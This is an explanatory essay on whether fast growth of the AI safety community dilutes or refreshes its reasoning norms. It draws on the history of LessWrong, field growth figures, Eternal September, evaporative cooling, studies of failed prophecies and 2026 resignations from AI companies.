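# Whether growth erodes or refreshes the epistemic culture of AI safety

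## AI safety communities, their norms of reasoning, and their growth

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Technical researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended ("alignment"), test them for dangerous abilities, and study their inner workings. Others work on law, policy, forecasting, or public advocacy. Many people in the field believe advanced AI could cause human extinction, an idea few outsiders took seriously for years.

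AI safety took shape mostly outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute some 25 years ago. In November 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment. In March 2009, Yudkowsky moved essays from the blog to a new site, LessWrong, and arranged them in "sequences" for newcomers to read in order. According to the EA Forum, activity on LessWrong had shrunk to a fraction of its peak by 2015 and recovered after a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017.

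LessWrong is still where many alignment researchers first post their findings and argue about them. The EA Forum plays a similar role for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and that came to treat AI as one of its main concerns. Donors with ties to that movement fund much of the field. Researchers work in safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and increasingly in university departments. Training programs supply researchers to all of these. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors for a few months.

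### The norms

A community's epistemic culture is its shared habits of forming, testing, criticizing and revising beliefs.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Someone who makes 100 claims at 70% confidence is well calibrated if about 70 of them turn out true, overconfident if only 50 do, and underconfident if 90 do. Testing calibration takes many claims, because even a perfectly calibrated person who makes just ten claims at 70% will get five or fewer right about 15% of the time. A person can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

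Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing view. The word inverts "straw man", a weak version that a debater sets up to knock down. For example, someone who favors a pause in AI development could straw-man opponents by claiming that they do not care about safety. A steelmanner would answer the harder objection that a pause would bind only the companies careful enough to obey it and would hand the lead to the others.

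Members also expect one another to say how sure they are. Forum posts often open with a line headed "epistemic status", where the writer might say that they are guessing or have checked only half the numbers. Gates (2026) warns near the top of *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that nobody has independently verified its claims and that "many views are lightly held". MATS (2026) ends an analysis of its own applicants with a list of conclusions that readers should not draw. One is that its alumni survey is unbiased, when successful and engaged alumni are more likely to answer.

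Changing one's mind in public is probably the hardest of the four. The comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post that estimates the size of the field, contain a small example. A reader objected that the estimate for 2015, about 50 people, looked too high, and suggested 30 as a more likely maximum. The author agreed and explained which assumption in the model had caused the error. Another reader noticed that the data listed one organization twice, and the author thanked them and promised to delete the duplicate.

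These habits predate LessWrong. Weather forecasters and psychologists had measured calibration for decades, and philosophers had long taught charity toward an opponent's argument. Yudkowsky, Hanson and their readers made these habits everyday norms on the forum, though from the start they were ideals that members followed unevenly. Transformer credits LessWrong with detailed, good-faith discussion that academic venues rarely offer, but also faults it for endorsing unsubstantiated claims about how future AIs would reason. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, warned on the forum that such claims led some established academics to see its users as very confident but poorly informed. Any argument that growth has spoiled the culture therefore should not assume that early members consistently followed its norms.

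### Eternal September

The fear that newcomers will wear such habits away has an old name on the internet, "Eternal September". Usenet was a worldwide system of discussion groups that predated the web. In the 1980s its users were mostly computer professionals, hobbyists and students, and newcomers usually arrived slowly enough to pick up the local manners. But each September a new class of North American university students got access all at once, broke the rules and annoyed existing users. Within weeks the students had either learned how to behave or lost interest, and the groups settled down until the next autumn.

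In late 1993 commercial internet providers began selling Usenet access to the general public, and beginners started arriving all year round. In January 1994 the user Dave Fischer wrote that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended". America Online, the provider that old users resented most, opened its gateway that March, though later retellings often date this to September 1993. "Eternal September" has since come to mean a permanent inflow of newcomers too large for a community to teach its norms. Usenet's old way of teaching them had depended on the quiet months between waves of newcomers, when experienced users outnumbered beginners and had time to correct them.

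In an interview for Motherboard's *It's September Forever*, Fischer said that regulars told new users to read for a week or two before posting, and that those who ignored the advice were "flamed into submission". New users therefore learned the norms largely through intimidation, and a quiet group may have been quiet because people were afraid to post. Fischer remembered early Usenet as a place of serious discourse but attributed much of that memory to "rose-tinting and confirmation bias", and came to think it was better to let everyone in. Veterans of any community, including LessWrong, may also remember its early years as better than they were.

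### How fast AI safety has grown

The most detailed public count, the September 2025 LessWrong post already mentioned, lists 70 technical and 49 non-technical organizations. It estimates each one's full-time staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work, for a total of about 1,100 people. The same author's count for 2022 was about 400.

Those totals imply growth of roughly 40% a year, but the fitted curves give only 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. The curves give lower rates partly because they start in 2010 and include a decade of slow growth. The analysis also uses each organization's 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early totals and lowers the estimated growth rate. The 40% figure, however, is too high because the 2025 list includes organizations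 that the 2022 list missed, and part of the apparent rise comes from better counting.

The current total is probably too low as well. One commenter noticed that the post's figures for past years had all been revised upward, and estimated that it might still be missing a third to a half of technical researchers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If the field had only 1,100 people, almost all of them would have taken BlueDot's courses, which is hard to believe even allowing for a year's growth and a looser definition of an AI safety job.

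80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew from "a few dozen" full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. That would mean growth of more than 50% a year, but the 2017 figure is uncertain because the LessWrong data show more than 100 technical researchers in 2016.

In the newest figures, reported by 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support entrants to the field, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers and 300 others in 2026. That would be about double the field's entire staff in the 2025 count. Many trainees will not find a job in the field, and some will take two fellowships, so the estimate is a poor measure of permanent growth. It is more useful as a guide to how many people could be learning the field's habits at any one time. Interest extends well beyond the trainees. De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, mentions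 a database of more than 16,000 candidates, from which the group's headhunters have helped to place just over 40 people since 2025.

MATS offers the best view of demand over time, though the published growth rates differ. In 2025, applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from would-be mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers who went on to work in the field grew only 1.25-fold. Growth of 1.8-fold a year compounds to about sixfold over three years, but Transformer reports a rise of roughly 20-fold over three years, which would require 2.7-fold growth every year. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows slower growth than either, with completed applications going from 1,184 for summer 2024 through 878, 1,454 and 1,296 to 2,210 for summer 2026, dipping every winter. The steeper rates probably include the program's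 first years, when the numbers were very small. The 2026 jump also coincided with a new central application process, which may have drawn in people who would not have applied before.

About 120 of those 2,210 applicants got an offer, or one in eighteen, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many newcomers a community has to absorb. The supply of teachers matters too, and at MATS, which is at the most selective end of the field, it has unexpectedly grown faster than intake. The page for the *Summer 2022* cohort lists between four and five fellows for every mentor, while the page for the *Summer 2026* cohort lists nearly one mentor per fellow.

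| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| Non-technical staff | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) | 71% | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| MATS applications, summer cohort | 1,184 (2024) | 2,210 (2026) | 37% | MATS |
| MATS fellows, summer cohort | 31 (2022) | 120 (2026) | 40% | MATS, MATS |
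| MATS mentors, summer cohort | 7 (2022) | 100 (2026) | 94% | MATS, MATS |

All of these figures predate the events of September 2026. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the danger that AI could cause human extinction. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that the industry may be racing toward catastrophe. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention over the next few days, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. New ways into the field had opened by mid-October, when *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human,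 a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down, and a free introductory course on Coursera.

Nobody appears to have published figures for how many people have entered AI safety by these routes. MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on June 7, too early to show any effect. Its winter 2027 cohort, whose applications have also closed, is the first that could. A jump in newcomers is plausible, but so far only the jump in attention has been documented.

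### Growth, turnover and changed recruitment

People who complain about newcomers often fail to distinguish growth, turnover and changes in recruitment. Growth adds members, while turnover replaces those who leave. A change in recruitment brings in a different kind of person, and it can happen at any rate of growth, including zero.

If 40 newcomers join a group of 100 people within a year and nobody leaves, the group ends the year with 140 members, 29% of them newcomers. If 40 of the original members leave, the group still has 100 members, but 40% are now newcomers, and only 60 original members remain to teach them instead of 100. A group can therefore have high turnover even when its size is stable. In general, if a group's size grows by a fraction *g* in a year and it loses a fraction *d* of its original members, newcomers make up (*g* + *d*) / (1 + *g*) of it at the year's end.

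The staff counts imply that at least 700 of the 1,100 people working in AI safety in 2025, or 64%, had joined within the previous three years, though both figures would be lower if part of the rise came from better counting. Departures would raise the share, but nobody has measured them well. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but the other 25% includes both people who left and people who never got a job in it.

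LessWrong's decline in the 2010s shows how much the departure of leading contributors can matter. Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fiction, and Scott Alexander, another leading contributor, started a separate blog. The EA Forum's account attributes the subsequent fall in the quality and frequency of posts to these moves and "other developments", and does not mention an influx of beginners.

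Recruitment has shifted too. Non-technical staff were a quarter of the field in the 2022 count and 45% in the 2025 count. For autumn 2026, MATS added one track for founders and organizers and another for biosecurity. The grassroots groups that Gates lists are looking for volunteers to campaign, which takes different skills from research. Campaigners can reason as carefully as mathematicians, but they will have read different things and will answer to a different audience. In 1994, Usenet grew at the same time as the mix of people joining it changed, so its history doesn't show which change did the damage.

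People hold three main positions on how growth affects the field's reasoning. Some say it erodes the epistemic culture because newcomers arrive faster than experienced members can pass on the norms. Others say it refreshes the culture because newcomers bring knowledge and doubts that a closed group no longer produces. A third group says the speed of growth matters little in itself, and the result depends on whom the field selects and how it trains them.

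## The case that rapid growth erodes good reasoning

Learning to steelman an opponent takes much longer than reading that one should. Most people learn by watching others argue and by having someone point out their mistakes. A newcomer to LessWrong who dismisses a theory as silly might get a reply asking what its best defender would say. After a few such replies, the newcomer may start asking that question unprompted. Each reply takes some time from an experienced member who also has a job to do.

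People who fear rapid growth argue that experienced members have time to correct most newcomers' mistakes only when newcomers are few. When too many people join at once, more mistakes go uncorrected, and the posts containing them become much of what the next newcomers read. Newcomers then copy habits from one another without knowing that anyone would object. As the discussion gets worse, the members with the best alternatives leave or stop posting, which leaves even fewer people to correct mistakes. The result is dilution, meaning that the community follows its norms less on average because members who have not absorbed them make up a larger share.

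Dilution might do more harm in AI safety than in an older field. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argues that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science, partly because their field is "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has no settled methods or standards of progress. In a mature science, careless researchers often discover their mistakes when an experiment fails. Alignment researchers can experiment on existing models, but they need arguments to judge whether the results will hold for much more capable ones, and it often takes another person to spot a bad argument.

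### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a community multiplies its membership by *G* every year and nobody leaves. *T* years ago it had *G*^(−*T*) times as many members as it has now, and all of them are still there. The share who joined in the last *T* years is therefore

1 − *G*^(−*T*).

At 25% annual growth (*G* = 1.25), 36% of members joined less than two years ago. In a community that doubles every year, 75% did. If 10% of members leave each year, the formula becomes 1 − (0.9/*G*)^*T*, and the shares rise to about 48% and 80%.

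The growth rates for AI safety that follow from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* run from 21% to about 40% a year.

| Growth per year | Members with under two years' tenure, no departures | The same, if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 32% | 45% |
| 25% | 36% | 48% |
| 30% | 41% | 52% |
| 40% | 49% | 59% |
| 100% | 75% | 80% |

These shares stay the same as long as the growth rate does. A community that grows by 25% a year is 36% newcomers in both its fifth year and its fiftieth. Steady growth alone therefore can't explain why a culture would keep getting worse. Growth would have to speed up, or teaching would have to fall behind.

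Rapid growth could outpace a community's ability to teach its norms. Suppose each experienced member can bring one newcomer up to standard every two years. A community of 100 experienced members that grows by 40% gets 40 newcomers in the first year and can teach 50, so everyone learns the norms. If it doubles instead, 100 newcomers arrive and only 50 learn, so 150 of the 200 members, or 75%, are up to standard. The next year 200 more people arrive, and the 150 can teach just 75 of them, so the share falls to 56%. After four years it is 32%. In this example, the culture survives indefinitely if growth stays below 50% a year, but decays if growth is faster.

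Nobody seems to have measured how many newcomers an experienced person in AI safety can teach, so it is unclear which side of the threshold the field is on. Teaching capacity can also grow, as it has at MATS.

The formula also uses time in the community as a measure of skill. A person who read LessWrong for ten years before taking a first job in AI safety counts as a newcomer, and so does a weather forecaster who arrives better calibrated than most veterans. Newcomers could also make up half the field and have little effect on its habits if a few long-standing members write the most widely read posts and decide whom to hire. On the other hand, the formula assumes that all members are equally likely to leave, whereas people who worry about dilution expect the best members to leave first.

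### Why good members leave

Soon after LessWrong opened, *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (Yudkowsky, 2009) described how new members might erode the quality of discussion in an online community. In this account, knowledgeable people gather because the conversation is good. Then a fool joins and the conversation gets a little worse, or much worse if the fool is just articulate enough that the regulars feel obliged to answer. The regulars stay, but the community attracts fewer good new members. A second fool arrives, "the two fools begin talking to each other", and some of the members with the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere leave.

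Yudkowsky mainly criticized moderators who hesitate to remove bad contributors because it feels like censorship. He argued that universities can safely praise free speech because they charge thousands of dollars for entry and their students fear bad grades. An online forum lacks these protections, so its moderators have to enforce standards, and its readers have to help by downvoting.

In this story, two fools are enough to start the decline, so a community could die this way without growing much. A community with strict moderators could also grow quickly and stay healthy. Growth makes the problem worse mainly by giving moderators more people to judge.

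The evidence for the story is Yudkowsky's memory of communities that, in his view, died because they trusted their moderators too little. He also guessed, without giving data, that when readers want to downvote a comment but fear an accusation of groupthink (agreement that comes from the wish to agree), the comment is bad at least nine times in ten. If the true figure is much lower, following his advice would suppress useful dissent. *Discourse Norms*, a later LessWrong post, argues that moderators of public spaces should have to meet a higher standard. It attributes the disagreement with Yudkowsky partly to the two writers having grown up at different times and seen different communities.

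Strict standards can also drive good members away. *Killing Socrates*, a 2023 LessWrong post, quotes an account of a period when the forum had little new material and some commenters wanted to be even harsher to authors so that they would write better posts. The authors said that harsh comments were a major reason they did not post. So newcomers are not necessarily to blame when good writers stop posting, and newcomers who see harsh comments every day may learn to write them.

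The newest version of the argument comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. His *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026) tells of a scientist whose breakthrough attracts a crowd of researchers to her field. Some discover that flashy results on easier problems bring publications and money, and others copy them. She dislikes conflict and does not object. Twenty years later the original problems are still unsolved, and most of the early scientists have moved to industry.

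In the comments, Habryka applied the story to AI safety. He estimated that more than half of the field's talent works at the leading AI companies, and he believed that those companies' incentives strongly influence how hard the field thinks alignment is. He suggested that the world might be better off if several existing fields had each studied AI on their own terms. He thought they would probably have reasoned less well but been harder to capture.

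One reader objected that divided groups are usually easier to co-opt, citing the conquistadors in the Americas. Habryka replied that AI safety is already poorly coordinated. He called it a "loose social movement" that follows whoever currently has the most prestige, and said he would feel better if it had formal membership and something like courts.

Habryka's story is a parable, and his claim about the companies is an impression. The claim is also more about who employs researchers than about how many there are. If half of a small, stable field worked for a few companies, those companies could influence its opinions in the same way.

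### Ideas that lose detail as they spread

Newcomers can also pick up a distorted version of a community's ideas before they join. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Vaughan (2017) argued that effective altruism consists of many connected ideas, and that some ways of spreading them remove the detail that makes them correct. He compared the problem to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as children whisper it down a line.

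His main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. The full argument covers who would otherwise have taken the job and whether the person could do more good in another one. Supporters had set it out in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis. When they gave simpler versions to journalists, they got headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

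Under the fidelity model, a high-fidelity method can convey many ideas, explains them in depth, lets people ask questions, and takes place somewhere they are willing to change their minds. A long personal conversation does well on all four criteria, unlike a political argument on Twitter, which fails them all. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* lists the model among those that guide the organization's work. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by a social media campaigner, accepts the model's central premises but disputes the conclusion that effective altruists should avoid social media.

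The model gives a reason to expect a trade-off between speed and quality. Each long conversation takes up experienced members' time, while a video or a news story takes no more of their time to reach a million people than to reach a few. Vaughan worried that the term "high impact" could be diluted. It then described causes with strong evidence, large scale, few people working on them and a good chance of success, but it might come to describe any cause with some evidence and a plausible plan. However, he was "uncertain about whether this is a serious worry".

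A related concern is that recruiters have a reason to use whatever argument works. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, effective altruism's recruitment programs have always, to some degree, judged their success mainly by how many people switch to careers in AI. A student organizer with that goal may leave out good counterarguments or not know them. Students who skim the reading can come away believing that AI is dangerous without being able to explain why. This is deference, which means adopting a view because a respected person holds it, without checking the reasons. Recruits who join this way may repeat the field's conclusions accurately but be unable to notice when one is wrong.

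*EA culture is special; we should proceed with intentionality*, a 2022 post written when effective altruism had suddenly become rich, uses the term "epistemic erosion" for a collective decline in the movement's reasoning. It blames money more than growing membership, arguing that generous grants attract people who want money or status and tempt existing members to accept weak arguments for whatever pays. Its evidence is a handful of anecdotes, which it labels "anecdata". In one, a person lied about their role in a university group to try to get funding from FTX, a cryptocurrency company that was then a major donor. A commenter on the post had gone to a conference hoping to discuss research ideas with junior people and was surprised by how many asked mainly about getting into prestigious companies and universities.

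Another comment under the post describes a problem caused by size itself. In a group of a few friends, a member who makes a mistake can tell the others. Once hundreds of people have relied on the mistaken analysis, and some have jobs that depend on it, admitting the error is much harder. A community could therefore become less willing to change its mind as it grows, even if every recruit were perfectly calibrated.

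### Wentworth's postmortem

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares most of the field's recruits to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that they work on problems that are easy to make progress on and avoid the ones that will decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer. She realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies "debate", in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, and produces small results. Wentworth thinks these results do not help with any problem that matters, but they give Bob something to show, so he stays and funders keep paying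 him. If this happens across the field, most of the researchers who remain will be like Bob.

A third researcher, Carol, briefly sees the hard part of a problem, has no idea where to begin, and turns back to something easier. Her friends in the field treat the easier work as useful, and she never has to ask whether it is. As people like Bob and Carol become more common, newcomers more often hear that such work is useful.

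Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruism's student clubs. He says the clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering students, while the hard problems need people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD. He would recruit such people and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

This argument differs from simple dilution in that Bob and Carol may learn the field's norms very well, including how to state their confidence and answer critics, and still work on the wrong thing because everyone around them does. The selection would also happen in a slowly growing field, since it depends on funders rewarding visible results. Wentworth admits that it would favor easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on.

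Commenters disputed his facts. MATS replied that undergraduates had made up only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programs. In its latest round, personal recommendations, posts on X and introductory courses had each brought in more applicants than student groups had. An organizer in France had already tried recruiting for raw ability, including medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but reported that the people who lasted were the motivated ones who reasoned well and had read Yudkowsky's sequences. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that the habits LessWrong tries to teach may matter more than a physics degree.

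Others defended working on easy problems. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible choice to work where progress is possible. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, pointed out that most work in many fields is bad, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the bad work also spreads best. The reply was that important AI research had often looked unpromising too, and that many academics had disliked GPT-2, an early language model. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

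Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, as another commenter noted, so some have probably spent years on questions that did not matter. A field can fail by working only on problems that seem hard, as well as by working only on easy ones.

The essay is an odd defense of careful reasoning, because Wentworth does not argue for his main premise, that the field is mostly streetlighting. He links to arguments elsewhere, apologizes for being unfair, and speculates about what other researchers are thinking, which a reviewer called "armchair psychologizing". He does not answer those researchers' best reasons for working on easier problems, as steelmanning would require. Wentworth was an established member of the community, so being new to its norms does not explain the omission.

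### Whether the old culture deserves protection

Growth can erode good reasoning only if the community reasoned well to begin with, and members disagree about its norms. In the comments on Habryka's post, one member wrote that LessWrong is for learning about each other's models of the world and "not for having an argument", and listed among its norms that members should not insult people about their knowledge of the original texts. A long reply called that a terrible norm, because someone who misstates a text needs to hear about it. The first member soon left the discussion. If experienced members disagree this much, a newcomer who breaks a norm may have learned a different version of it.

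The best evidence in the old culture's favor is its record on AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) describes his surprise that most people at a 2015 effective altruism conference wanted to talk about AI. He was then a journalist at Vox, and he wrote that the movement was being distracted by a technology that did not exist. He now says he was plainly wrong. Several people he met there went on to shape the field, including Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research and of Anthropic.

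Matthews also cites more precise forecasts, including predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from the same community, made at the end of 2024. He calls them very accurate, although they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Many readers initially thought the timelines in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* were far too fast. The report projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, but Matthews says the actual figure is on course to reach $650–700 billion, which would make the projection about 20–26% too low.

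The community deserves credit for this achievement, but it is weaker evidence of good calibration. The prediction that AI would become very important is a single claim, however many people believed it, and testing calibration requires many claims. Matthews also picked his examples after seeing who had succeeded. He acknowledges that members of the community disagree about a great deal, and that similar speculation by the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, went badly wrong. He is not a neutral judge, because he now works for a foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, that has long funded work on AI risk.

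People can also be right that AI would improve quickly but wrong about how it would become dangerous. Critics on LessWrong complain that many of the community's older theories about the danger made no predictions anyone could test in advance.

henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, accepts that the forecasts were good but asks what people did with them. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also helped turn language models into useful products. Others in the movement worked out how predictably models improve with size, which gave companies the confidence to spend far more on training. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway. If it would not have, the community saw the danger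 early and then helped to create it, which is a serious failure of judgment for a group that prides itself on thinking clearly about consequences.

Cotra and Wildeford made their forecasts at the end of 2024, after years of growth, so the accuracy of those forecasts can't show that the smaller community of 2015 reasoned better than the larger one that followed. If anything, it suggests that the best forecasters kept their skill as the community grew, though two forecasters are poor evidence about everyone else.

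## The case that newcomers correct a closed group

A small community whose members have all learned its norms can still reason badly if they share a mistake and the people who would have noticed it have left or never joined. Those who welcome growth think this is the greater danger. In their view, long-standing members are poor judges of the culture's health because they found its beliefs convincing enough to stay. Newcomers have not yet built careers or friendships on those beliefs, so they can question assumptions that veterans no longer notice.

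### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky made one of the main arguments for tolerating dissent, though he later urged moderators to be stricter. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), he asks why some cults seem to grow more fanatical after a prophecy fails or a scandal exposes their founder. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given away everything they own because they expect a flying saucer find it very hard to admit they were wrong, so they look for reasons to believe even more strongly.

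In evaporative cooling, a group grows more extreme or uniform because its moderate or doubting members leave first. Yudkowsky pointed out that a group can become more fanatical this way even if none of its members do. The name comes from physics, where physicists can cool a gas by holding it in a trap that only the fastest atoms escape. Each takes more than its share of energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls. Similarly, the members most likely to leave a cult after a shock are the relatively skeptical ones, who had been restraining the others.

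Suppose five people are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% confident in a claim. Bad news lowers each person's confidence by 10 percentage points. The two least confident people then leave, and two newcomers later join at 30% and 40%.

| Stage | Members' confidence (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 | 58% |
| After the news | 10, 30, 50, 70, 80 | 48% |
| After two doubters leave | 50, 70, 80 | 67% |
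| After two newcomers join | 30, 40, 50, 70, 80 | 54% |

The news makes all five people less confident, but the departures leave the group more confident than it was at the start. Someone who polled only the current members might think the news had strengthened their belief. The two newcomers then undo about two-thirds of the rise that the departures caused. They can do this without special knowledge because they are not already convinced.

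If the news lowers everyone's confidence by *s* points and the same two people leave, the other three average 76.7 − *s*. That is above the original average of 58 only when *s* is less than about 19, so worse news leaves the group less confident than before even though its doubters have gone.

Yudkowsky gave two examples. Followers of the novelist Ayn Rand split when they learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden. Many followed Branden, and those who stayed with Rand were her strongest believers, perhaps along with some undecided members who now heard only one side. On a mailing list about human enhancement, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list's politics moved left. Yudkowsky based both accounts on his own impressions and on what others had told him.

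Yudkowsky concluded that groups should wait until well after an expulsion seems justified, because removing today's outlier turns someone else into the oddball. An articulate person who disagrees with everything can still be useful, since they make milder critics look reasonable. He admitted that this theory of moderation "may not have served me too well in practice", and he thought that technical mailing lists sometimes have to exclude kind people who don't know the subject. Together, this advice is to keep critics who understand the discussion and remove people who don't, which is difficult because a moderator who is sure of a belief may take disagreement as a sign of misunderstanding.

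Yudkowsky could not recall seeing the analogy with atoms elsewhere, but the mechanism was older. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave or complain. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organization loses the complaints that might have improved it. When parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, for example, the public schools lose their most demanding critics. Loyalty can help by keeping these people in the organization long enough to complain.

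The political theorist Russell Hardin described a similar process in extremist groups. As moderates leave, the remaining members hear mostly from one another, and the little they know all supports the same conclusion. Hardin called this a "crippled epistemology". The members may reason sensibly from what they have heard, so teaching them to reason better would help them less than new information from someone outside the group.

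### What happened after failed prophecies

The arithmetic of evaporative cooling is sound, but it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in real groups. The best-known case comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted a catastrophic flood for December 21, 1954, and promised that aliens would rescue her followers. The psychologists joined the group by posing as believers, and reported that when neither the flood nor the aliens came, committed members kept their faith and began recruiting eagerly. The book became the classic evidence for cognitive dissonance. Yudkowsky explained the same case by evaporative cooling instead, noting that one member walked out immediately after the saucer failed to land.

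*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that his book's main claims are false. Martin's followers had recruited energetically before the date. Afterward the group dissolved, and Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the aliens to pick anyone up physically. The researchers had also influenced the events they described. Martin regarded Riecken, one of the researchers, as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he criticized her first attempt to explain it, walked out, and returned to announce that his doubts had vanished. Martin wrote her famous message, which said the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, only after he returned.

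Some details in the book fit evaporative cooling. The psychologists counted only eight of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, as heavily committed, and several less committed followers left before the last deadline passed. But if Kelly is right, those who stayed soon gave up the prophecy too, so the departures did not leave behind a more convinced group.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, thinks Kelly's focus on recruitment is too narrow. In *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he told The Debrief that Martin and her two closest followers became more committed to UFOs despite the failure. That would fit evaporative cooling, but all three had held broadly similar beliefs before they met, and they continued to hold them in a subculture where such beliefs were common. The group is also a poor test of any theory because the researchers and their paid observers made up about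 a third of it.

Kelly also lists later studies of Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which found the burst of recruitment that Festinger's theory predicts. He suspects scholars overestimate how well religious groups survive failed prophecies because the groups that collapsed are harder to find. If so, the comebacks Yudkowsky set out to explain are rarer than he thought.

The most detailed of these cases also counts against evaporative cooling. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes a small Baha'i sect in Montana that set twenty dates for the apocalypse or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. Members built fallout shelters before the first, a nuclear war predicted for April 29, 1980. When the war didn't come, the leader told them to teach "as you never have before" and brought a large box of books for them to hand out,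 but nobody took one. Attendance at meetings fell sharply, but nobody formally left for six months, and those who did leave usually blamed doctrinal or personal disputes.

Over the next fifteen years, the members who stayed cared less and less about the predicted dates. In the 1990s, members who had lived through earlier failed predictions were the least likely to take a new one seriously, while some newer members attended civil defense workshops and stored survival gear. By 1996, Balch and colleagues found only one member who still put much weight on the predictions, though the others continued to believe in their leader's mission.

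In Montana, the veterans of several shocks were the members most skeptical about the dates, although they should have been the most convinced if evaporative cooling were at work. The newcomers were the ones preparing for disaster. They had chosen to join a group that predicted the end of the world, and they had not yet seen its predictions fail repeatedly. A research field differs from a sect in many ways, but it also attracts people who already find its message plausible.

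### Departures from AI companies in 2026

If the people most worried about AI leave the companies that build it, those who remain could be less worried on average, an effect called evaporative cooling. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains Benton's departure, about two weeks before Coxon's. In an October essay in Transformer, Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, asked people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. If only the most worried employees leave, people more comfortable with the risks will make more of the decisions about the most powerful systems.

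Bengio acknowledged real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. How much a company loses when worried employees leave therefore depends on how much influence they have. If managers ignore their objections anyway, the company loses little useful criticism.

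There is no sign that most doubters have left. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who thought there was "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control" but had accepted that the race would happen. Such employees keep the average level of worry high, but may have little effect on what their companies do.

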